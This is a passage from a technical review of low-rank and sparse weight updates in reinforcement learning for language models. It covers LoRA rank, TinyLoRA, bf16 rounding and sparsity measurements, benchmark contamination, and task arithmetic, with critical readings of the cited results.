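(DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length of each column of a weight matrix separately from its direction.)

On the plain averages, full fine-tuning gained only 2.2 points and the rank-32 adapter gained nothing, so the failure of the rank-1 adapter is poor evidence of a minimum rank. Yin and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method in the main comparison, although Thinking Machines found that adapters do best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. The two results can therefore both be right, since rank 1 is enough with a well-chosen learning rate and a starting model that has a lot left to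 gain, but can easily fail otherwise.

### When a higher rank makes training collapse

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that a higher adapter rank can ruin training. They trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-8B on DeepMath's 5,399 hardest problems, using the same settings for every rank.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
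| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Lack of capacity can't explain the collapse, because a rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can. Training failed to find a good solution that was available. Kazakov and Javat examined the collapsed adapters and found that most of the update lay in a few directions, so the extra rank was largely unused.

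They tried sampling 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem, but this did not fix training at rank 256. Larger batches made training worse. Rank 64, which had worked with batches of 64, collapsed with batches of 128 and 256 in both of the runs they tried. However, they always made a single pass through the data, so the larger batches also cut the number of training steps from 674 to 337 and 168.

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same starting model and problems from the same collection. They chose the learning rate separately for each setting and kept it constant during training. In Kazakov and Javat's main setup, a constant learning rate made every method collapse immediately, so they lowered it gradually instead. Their setup seems to have been fragile in general, and they attribute the disagreement to a combination of batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. The conference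 abstract of *Structure Over Scale* called the failure "irrecoverable", but the full version describes a stability boundary that moves with the training settings, which their evidence supports better.

DoRA and QuanTA stayed stable over a wider range of settings. QuanTA builds a high-rank update from a chain of small trained blocks, and its best run reached 84.0% with at most 35 million trained parameters. DoRA also outperformed ordinary adapters in Yin's comparison, so there is some agreement that plain LoRA is not the best small adapter for reinforcement learning.

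Kazakov and Javat repeated the experiment with two other pretrained-only models, Llama-3.1-8B and the independently developed Apertus 8B. Neither model scored above 4% with any adapter they tried. Kazakov and Javat note that Qwen was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the other two, and suggest that the best form of update depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A simpler explanation is that the problems were too hard for these models to earn much reward with any adapter, since Thinking Machines' rank-1 adapters did improve Llama on easier problems. If so, the success of a small adapter depends first on whether the starting model can already solve some of the training problems, as one would expect if training elicits abilities the model already has.

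### From three million parameters to thirteen

An ordinary adapter can't go below rank 1, which still means n_in + n_out trained numbers for every matrix. To get further down, Morris and colleagues devised TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W as follows:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Only the v's on the right-hand side change during training. U, Σ and V hold the output directions, singular values and input directions of the r strongest components in the singular value decomposition of W. Each P is a random r × r matrix drawn once before training. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 in their main experiments because higher values made the results worse.

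The update acts on an input x in three steps. Vᵀx gives the two components of x along the strongest input directions. The 2 × 2 matrix in brackets mixes these components. UΣ then scales the results and adds them to the output along the two strongest output directions. Training changes only how much each random matrix contributes to the 2 × 2 matrix.

Each matrix now needs only u trained numbers. With u = 1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs 196, because it has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each. Sharing the same v across several matrices lowers the count further. If about fifteen matrices share each number, the whole model needs 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in bf16. If all 196 matrices share one number, training can only move the weights forwards or backwards along a single line, which the random matrices fix before training starts.

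Training a single parameter raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K by about four points. Training 13 parameters raised it from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

The starting figure of 76% is questionable because the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in the paper's table of six tests. Training 13 parameters improves on that baseline by less than four points. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shows a similar mismatch. After training with 100 parameters, it averages 74% in one experiment, below the table's 76% for the untrained model. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Changes to the prompt or the rules for extracting answers can easily shift a score by this much. If that happened here, a good part of the jump from 76% to 91% may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

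Morris and colleagues trained on harder competition problems for the results in the table, which covers six tests: GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Recovered shares are in brackets.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1 (29%) | 50.1 (66%) | – |
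| 252 (3B) or 196 (7B) | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
| 504 (3B) or 392 (7B) | 46.1 (88%) | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| About 100,000 | 46.9 (93%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from an earlier project by another group, whose training recipe they followed. They picked the best learning rate for each size of update. Both choices add some uncertainty to the shares, though hardly enough to overturn the general result.

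Larger models need fewer trained parameters. The 7B model recovers more than twice the share that the 3B model does when each has about one trained parameter for every fifteen or sixteen matrices. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. They suggest that a handful of parameters may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights, though such models are far larger than those they tested.

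With 196 parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovers only 29% of the gain, much less than the other two models, even though it had more mathematical pretraining than either. This suggests that the size of the update needed doesn't depend only on the mathematical knowledge in the weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a pretrained-only model, and part of what reinforcement learning adds to it may be what the instruction-tuned models had learned in earlier fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also had more to add, 22 points compared with 15. The exact figure of 29% is shaky, since doubling the parameters to 392 raises the share to 70%, and a further sixteenfold increase adds almost nothing. Training with 196 parameters could also have gone badly.

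TinyLoRA works even though it only allows updates in the strongest singular directions of W, which is evidence against Yin and colleagues' explanation for PiSSA's failure. PiSSA starts the adapter from those directions, and its average fell to 0.2% in their comparison. They argue that reinforcement learning naturally avoids those directions, so forcing updates into them wrecks the model. PiSSA may instead have failed because its matrices start with large values rather than B = 0, so that the same learning rate changed the weights too much at each step.

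### Worked solutions need a larger adapter

Morris and colleagues also used TinyLoRA for supervised training on GSM8K's own answers. With 13 parameters, this raised the score from 76% to 83%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 84% and 95%, respectively. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters, and they estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

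They attribute the gap to what the model has to learn. A worked solution includes a method, but also a particular wording, layout and order of presentation, and nothing in the data marks which of these matter for getting the answer right. Supervised training teaches the model to predict all of it. In reinforcement learning, the reward marks what matters. Features unrelated to correctness appear in both good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel out over many samples.

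The experiment tested supervised training on GSM8K's answers, so it does not show that supervised training needs more parameters in general. These answers are short worked solutions, not the long traces that Li and colleagues used. A model that already solves 76% of the problems in its own way may gain little from imitating someone else's solutions. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs could behave differently.

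The result shows that a reward can steer a model by adjusting very few parameters, but this isn't direct evidence for elicitation either. It may work partly because the model writes all the solutions itself, so training only has to favour some of them over others. But this describes how reinforcement learning starts. Over a long run, the model could come to write solutions that it would almost never have produced before.

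### Qwen, Llama and leaked test problems

Morris and colleagues obtained their most striking results with Qwen models. They estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five parameters, but reached 85% with about 500. With 100 parameters, the 3B Llama model reached 60% and the 3B Qwen model reached 74%. Differences in architecture could contribute to the gap, and Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

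*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives evidence for a stronger version of this suspicion. It finds that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included problems from MATH500, AMC and AIME, a flaw known as contamination. The study followed up on results in which random or even incorrect rewards seemed to improve Qwen2.5's mathematics, while Llama seldom benefited. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so whatever improved the scores must already have been in the model. On a contaminated test, that could be a memorised answer.

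Three of the six tests in the TinyLoRA table are on the contaminated list, and the 7B instruction-tuned model's scores can be split accordingly:

| Recovered share | MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 | GSM8K, Minerva, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 13 parameters | 75% | 42% |
| 196 parameters | 84% | 90% |

With 13 parameters, the model recovers much more on the suspect tests, as expected if the smallest updates mainly helped the model recall memorised material. With 196 parameters, the difference disappears. This is only weak evidence, because AIME and AMC are small tests and the other three may also have leaked. To avoid leakage, *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduces a generator of new arithmetic problems that no model can have seen. These problems would be a good test for a 13-parameter update.

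Contamination can't explain all the results. Thinking Machines' rank-1 results also hold for Llama. On AIME 2025, Tina's best adapter raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 8 out of 30. This gain is small, and so is the test, but memorised answers can't have produced it because the problems appeared after DeepSeek had released Tina's starting model. The evidence for rank-1 adapters, which have millions of parameters, is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence for adapters with tens of parameters comes mostly from Qwen models.

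Contamination is also compatible with elicitation. If Qwen responds to smaller updates because it has seen more worked mathematics, this supports the idea that small updates bring out what the model learned in pretraining. But contamination affects what they bring out, which could range from a general skill to familiar solution patterns to the answers themselves. A high score on a leaked test could come from any of these.

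### Outside mathematics

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warned that their findings might not carry over to other fields. Zhu, Alur and Kang applied TinyLoRA to mathematics, programming, general-knowledge questions, and turning plain-English questions into SQL database queries in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026). They wanted updates that could be described very briefly, because this let them prove a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

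They started from Qwen3.5-4B and trained 3,984 parameters, 16 for each of 249 matrices. After training, they rounded every parameter to one of five values. The resulting updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so the largest fits into one kilobyte. The updates kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of a rank-64 adapter trained by reinforcement learning. These percentages compare total scores, which include what the starting model could already do, so they are higher than the share of the adapter's gain that the updates recovered. On the SQL task, however, the starting model scored only 4% and the small update raised this to 64%, so nearly all of the final score was gain.

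Zhu and colleagues trained the rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher for these small adapters instead of training them on rewards. The model with the small adapter generated its own solutions, and the teacher graded every token. In mathematics, this produced about 10% more reward than applying reinforcement learning to the small adapter directly. The small adapter could therefore hold most of the improvement, but the right update was easier to find with a larger adapter as the teacher.

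This result also complicates the explanation of why supervised training needs more parameters. A teacher that grades every token provides far more information than a single reward per solution, but the tiny adapter learned better from the teacher's grades, so the amount of information in the training signal can't be the whole problem. Whether the signal pushes the model toward irrelevant changes may matter more. Here the teacher was the same model with a rank-64 adapter, so its style was probably close to the student's, and the student was learning from its own solutions.

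Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method gives the model new capabilities, but this is doubtful for the SQL task. An answer counts only if the model puts its final query between the prescribed tags, so a starting score of 4% could easily come from a model that can write SQL but doesn't use the tags. The same doubt applies to their tests across subjects. The largest carry-over was from mathematics to general knowledge, where an update trained only on mathematics guaranteed an accuracy 25.9 points above the starting model's. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that mathematical training improves reasoning broadly, but both tasks require the final answer in the same kind of box, and a model that learned only to use the box would improve on both.

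The evidence for low-rank reinforcement learning is broader for adapters of more ordinary size. *GeoRA* (2026) describes an adapter that starts from the main directions in which reinforcement learning tends to change the weights. It beat other low-rank methods in mathematics, medicine and coding, on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Updates of a few dozen parameters, by contrast, have so far succeeded mainly with Qwen on mathematics.

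## Which weights change: measurements on released checkpoints

Adapters restrict an update before training begins, but researchers can also train every weight and then check which ones changed. When a developer has released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after fine-tuning, this only requires subtracting one from the other. Most weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning, but much of this apparent sparsity comes from the number format in which developers store weights. The sparsity is therefore weaker evidence for elicitation than it first seems.

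### Sparse after reinforcement learning, dense after supervised training

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its stored value changed by at most 10⁻⁵ during training. By this definition, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. Their most informative case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained-only model, with no reasoning traces to imitate. After about 8,000 training steps, 86% of its weights were unchanged.

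In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined matrix by matrix, nearly every matrix across the layers had a similar share of changed weights. The layer normalisation weights, a small set that rescales the numbers passing between layers, were the exception and hardly changed. In newer models with seven billion weights, however, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that most changes from reinforcement learning fall in the middle layers.

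Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They first trained all of a model's weights. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. With PRIME, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the full run 69.8%. Restricted training also did slightly better with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

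The two runs also ended with similar weights. With the usual tolerance, 90.5% of the weights agreed for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO, and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ all of them did. The frozen weights agree by construction, so the overall percentages are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. If 23% of the weights were free to change, as in the released PRIME model, a disagreement of 9.5% means about two fifths of the free weights ended with different values. Agreement at the looser tolerance adds little evidence, because Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate here was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴.

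Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59.1%, compared with 23.0% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. But some overlap would occur without one, because an update of a given size is more likely to register as a change in a small weight than in a large one.

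### What rounding hides

The reason is bf16 rounding. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Around 0.02 the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. The stored value nearest to 0.02 is 0.02002, and the next one up is 0.02014. If training adds 0.00005, the result is 0.02007, which rounds back to 0.02002, and the change is lost. Around 0.002 the gap is only 0.000015, so the same change of 0.00005 moves the weight by three steps.

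Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, which has about seven significant digits. Small changes can accumulate in that copy until they are large enough to change the rounded bf16 value. But the model computes its answers with the bf16 weights, and developers usually release only those.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) that a fixed tolerance is a poor way to compare bf16 values. (They are a different group from Zhu, Alur and Kang, who trained the one-kilobyte updates.) A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves more than a hundred bf16 steps, yet a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ counts it as unchanged. For weights below about 0.002, even neighbouring bf16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart. When both checkpoints are in bf16, this error can only make an update look sparser than it is.

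Mukherjee and colleagues had measured the effect themselves in an appendix. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ comes close to demanding exact equality.

| Fine-tuned model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
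| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

(GRPO and PPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms. KTO learns from answers labelled good or bad.)

Changing the tolerance lowers the headline figure from 96% to 72% and more than doubles the share of changed weights for the Mistral model. It has little effect for other models.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%, which is equivalent to asking whether the two stored values are identical. They applied it to a newer set of models, some of which appear here:

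| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on R1's solutions | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks (ProRL v2) | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.9% |
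| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all the models measured, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The contrast between the two methods therefore holds under a better measurement. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained-only model, because they reached similar levels in mathematics. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning come from unusually long training on a broad mixture of tasks. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that updates become less sparse as reinforcement learning continues.

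Two experiments show that the sparsity depends largely on rounding. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more of the changes were large enough to survive rounding, and the sparsity mostly disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the same training in float32 instead of bf16. The resulting models performed identically to the bf16 models, but their weight updates were not sparse.

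The float32 result is a serious problem for treating sparsity as evidence of elicitation. The same training produces a weight update that looks sparse in one format and dense in another, yet the resulting models can do the same things, and whether they could do them before training can't depend on the format.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight changes at each step while training five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Rounding to bf16 erases changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. At the paper's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is too small to alter any weight larger than about 0.0008, and most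 weights are larger than that.

These measurements correct part of the original interpretation, in which Mukherjee and colleagues described about 70% of the weights in PRIME as untouched throughout training. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, nearly every weight receives an update at every step, but most updates are too small to change the weight's bf16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes float32 updates that can be nearly dense while about 99% of the bf16 values stay the same.

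The sparsity is still useful for reducing data transfer during training. Large training projects often update the model on some machines and generate its attempts on others, so they have to send the new weights across after each step. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the bf16 values that changed. This cuts the transfer for a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines reconstruct exactly the same model.

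### Distilled reasoners are not sparse updates

Many open reasoning models were trained on another model's traces, and the sparsity finding does not apply to them. One example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for Tina, the nine-dollar adapter, and for several of the models that Zhu and colleagues measured. SFT on R1's solutions taught it long-form reasoning and changed 97.2% of its weights. Reinforcement learning then changed about half of them to make DeepScaleR. Someone who measured only the second stage could easily conclude from its fairly sparse update that long-form reasoning requires few weight changes, although the model had already learned it in the first stage.

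Updates that start from a pretrained-only model can also be sparse. R1-Zero's update is sparse, and reinforcement learning in mathematics left 80% of the weights in Qwen3-8B-Base unchanged. So the sparse pattern isn't limited to models that already write long chains of thought. It depends more on the training method than on what the model learns.

A dense update isn't evidence that training taught the model something new either, since Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter recovered most of the gain from the same kind of training. The SFT checkpoints show only which weights changed when training could update all of them.

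### Why on-policy training moves the weights less

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just written itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of weights that change depends more on this than on which training method is used. When they used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct solutions, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO left 81% unchanged in a model that had first trained on similar data, but only about 7% in models for which the data were unfamiliar. Removing an explicit penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

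Shenfeld and colleagues studied how far the model's behaviour moves. They measured this by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

Here p is the starting model, q is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. They proved that sampling from p and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution with the smallest divergence from p among all distributions that are always correct.

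Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Keeping only its correct solutions gives 75% A and 25% B. Each method is now 2.5 times as likely, so the divergence is log 2.5, or 0.92. Training on a teacher's traces that always use method B would give a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. If the traces always use a method the model originally used once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is 6.91. All three trained models solve the problem every time, but on-policy training produces the one closest to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that standard reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully successful model it can represent.

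Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it pushes the model away from wrong answers. Lai and colleagues (2025) suggested that learning from these negative examples explains why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better. To separate this effect from that of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions in four ways, using either on-policy or fixed data, with and without negative examples. Both on-policy methods, including the one that trained only on correct answers, changed the model's behaviour less and caused less forgetting. Both fixed-data methods gave results similar to ordinary SFT.

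However, staying close in behaviour is different from moving the weights only slightly. In an image-classification experiment small enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to measure everything, the KL divergence used here predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93, or 0.96 with p and q exchanged. Measures of how far the weights moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

The learning rate is another possible cause of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates than SFT because higher rates make it unstable. In their tests, this happened above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Comparisons between released checkpoints can't separate the effects of the learning rate and the data, since developers choose both. Rounding can also suppress small changes in SFT. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly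 in bf16 requires larger learning rates than training in float32, to make up for the changes that rounding removes.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the original group, suggests how the two causes may work together. It measured whether each new gradient points the same way as the average of recent ones. The two were almost parallel in SFT (cosine similarity 0.997) and unrelated in reinforcement learning (−0.007). Suppose a weight near 0.02 receives 400 updates of 10⁻⁶ each. If all the updates have the same sign, the weight moves by 0.0004, more than three times the gap between adjacent bf16 values at that size. If the signs are random, it typically moves by only √400, or 20, updates' worth, which is 0.00002 and is lost to rounding. Successive updates in SFT therefore add up to visible changes, while many of those in reinforcement learning cancel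 out.

The choice of optimizer can also greatly change the sparsity of the update. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as the rest. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so most barely move. Mukherjee and colleagues used both to train Qwen3-8B in mathematics. The variant of Adam left 91.3% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99% unchanged, so SGD altered several hundred times fewer weights. Yet the two models had similar average scores over six tests, 69.5% with the Adam variant and 70.0% with SGD. The results table has no scores for the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much training with either optimizer improved accuracy.

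### Nearly full rank, with one dominant direction

The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in 2025 were sparse but had over 99% of the maximum rank. This seems to conflict with the finding that rank-1 adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) link the two results. They used the singular value decomposition to split each matrix's update from full reinforcement learning into rank-1 pieces. They kept only the strongest piece, scaled it up to the norm of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. On average, the result reached 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

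Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but the figure is a ratio of total scores. The difference is small here. Their Qwen3-8B model averaged 35.5% after the first twentieth of full training and 53.4% at the end. Even with 35.5% as the starting score, reaching 99.17% of the final score means recovering about 98% of the gain.

A matrix can have nearly full rank and still have one dominant direction, because rank counts every independent direction equally, even very weak ones. In a typical update from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the strongest component had 19.3% of the total norm. Since norms add up as squares, this is under 4% of the sum of squared changes, with the rest spread over many weaker directions. Cai and colleagues had to enlarge the strongest component about fivefold for it to work as well as it did. Performance peaked at 0.7 times that enlarged size,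 which is still over three times the original. Other strong components also improved reasoning when tested individually, though by less.

Rounding can also raise the rank of an update. The earlier matrix E has 0.01 in all four cells and rank 1. If the weights in two opposite corners were large enough that rounding removed their changes, the result would be D, which has rank 2. In a large matrix, rounding removes changes in an irregular pattern, which can turn a low-rank update into one of nearly full rank. Rounding isn't the only cause of high rank, however. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried.

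The same procedure failed badly for supervised training:

| Training method | Norm of the update | Strongest piece's share of the norm | Accuracy relative to full training, strongest piece only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed traces | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

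(The accuracies are for MATH500.)

Cai and colleagues conclude that the low-rank structure is characteristic of reinforcement learning and largely absent from supervised training. But part of the contrast may come from their method. The SFT update was already about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, and matching its full norm with only the strongest piece meant enlarging that piece thirteenfold. The resulting relative accuracy of 2.5% is probably far below the starting model's, so the enlarged piece seems to have broken the model. Enlargement can't be the whole explanation, since keeping 90% of the pieces requires very little of it and still gave SFT a relative accuracy of only 47%. The model may depend on many weak pieces together, or on changes that the reconstruction left out.

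The test shows that a finished SFT update can't be compressed to rank 1, which doesn't mean that SFT needs a higher rank. Ward and colleagues imposed rank 1 from the start, so training could make that single direction as effective as possible. Nothing in full fine-tuning pushes the changes to concentrate in one direction.

The dominant direction also develops so steadily that Cai and colleagues could predict its later course from early checkpoints with a nearly straight line. After 40% of the DAPO training, their Qwen3-8B model averaged 46.3% on six tests. Extrapolating the strongest component of each update raised the average to 53.3%, almost the same as full training. They fitted the line using scores on one of the tests, MATH500, but scores on the other five improved too. If this much of the training only continues in a direction already visible early on, reinforcement learning seems to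 gradually amplify skills more than it repeatedly discovers new ones. That fits elicitation, although a new skill could also grow steadily once training had found it.

### Principal directions and the clash with TinyLoRA

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the reason some weights change and others don't. They propose three causes, which they call gates. First, on-policy training limits how much each step changes the model's behaviour, which also limits how far the weights can move. Second, the structure the weights acquired in pretraining steers the steps away from each matrix's principal directions, the singular vectors with the largest singular values. Third, bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so the regions the steps are steered toward stand out as a sparse pattern.

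Rounding and small steps have direct experimental support, but the evidence for steering is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its strongest singular directions and called the positions with the largest entries its principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. But principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need a larger change before their bf16 value changes. When they excluded the small principal weights, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further, which would be expected from either steering or rounding.

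Another experiment tested whether the structure of the pretrained weights affects which weights change. It rotated or reordered the attention weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output. After reinforcement learning, the changed positions in those layers no longer matched those of an ordinary run, while the other layers still matched. This suggests that the pattern depends on the arrangement of the pretrained weights and not only on the training data. However, reordering moves weights to new positions, so the match would fall even if training changed exactly the same weights.

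In a third comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while freezing different sets of weights, and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
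| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal half worked worst, though it trailed the other half by only about 1.5 points. Training a random selection also came within about two points of full training, so the choice of weights can't be critical. The table has no score for the starting model, but Yin and colleagues measured 32.4% for it on AIME 2024 under different settings. The principal-only run scored 30.2% on that benchmark after 320 steps, so it may have learned very little by then.

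This seems to conflict with the success of TinyLoRA, which confines the update to each matrix's two strongest singular directions.

The two results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues describe the updates that unrestricted training usually makes, while Morris and colleagues show that training can also find a good update when confined to the principal directions. The restrictions also differ, because principal weights are a set of positions in the matrix, whereas an update along TinyLoRA's singular directions can alter almost any entry.

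Step size may explain the rest. Zhu and colleagues regard the principal directions as sensitive, meaning that a small change along them has a large effect on the model's output. A large step could then easily overshoot, but a well-chosen change to very few numbers could achieve a lot. Their tests of PiSSA, the adapter that starts from the principal directions, fit this. PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and it often collapsed at the higher learning rates. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, chose the best learning rate for each size of update. Running TinyLoRA on weaker singular directions of the same model, with the learning rate tuned separately, would show whether the principal directions help, hurt or make no difference.

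## Adding one model's reasoning update to another model

Researchers can subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's and add the difference to a third model. This often improves the third model's reasoning without further training if the models are closely related. But updates from medical and foreign-language training transfer in the same way, so we can't infer from a successful transfer whether the update elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

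### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. They call a model's whole weight update a task vector, τ, and can add it to any model with the same architecture:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Here θ is the model that receives the update and λ sets its strength. Adding τ to its own starting model with λ = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model. A negative λ subtracts the update, and adding several vectors combines their fine-tunes. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out data.

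"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using updates from eight image-classification tasks. In the largest version, subtracting a task's update reduced accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test used as a control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same size in every layer reduced average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%, so the direction of the update mattered, not just its size. When all eight updates were added to a single model, it kept on average 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separate fine-tunes.

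These experiments used models with the same pretraining because the order of units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose one unit in a network responds to digits and the next to brackets. Swapping the two, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. An independently trained network may well have them in the opposite order, so an update meant for the digit unit would change the bracket unit instead. Fine-tunes of the same pretrained model start with their units in the same order and usually keep it.

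A related property is linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low along the straight line between two models A and B:

L(tA + (1 − t)B) ≤ max(L(A), L(B)) + ε, for every t from 0 to 1

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have this property. It makes a transplant more likely to work but doesn't guarantee it. The inequality applies only to points between A and B, and a transplant adds the difference between A and B to a third model.

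### A reasoning vector from two Qwen models

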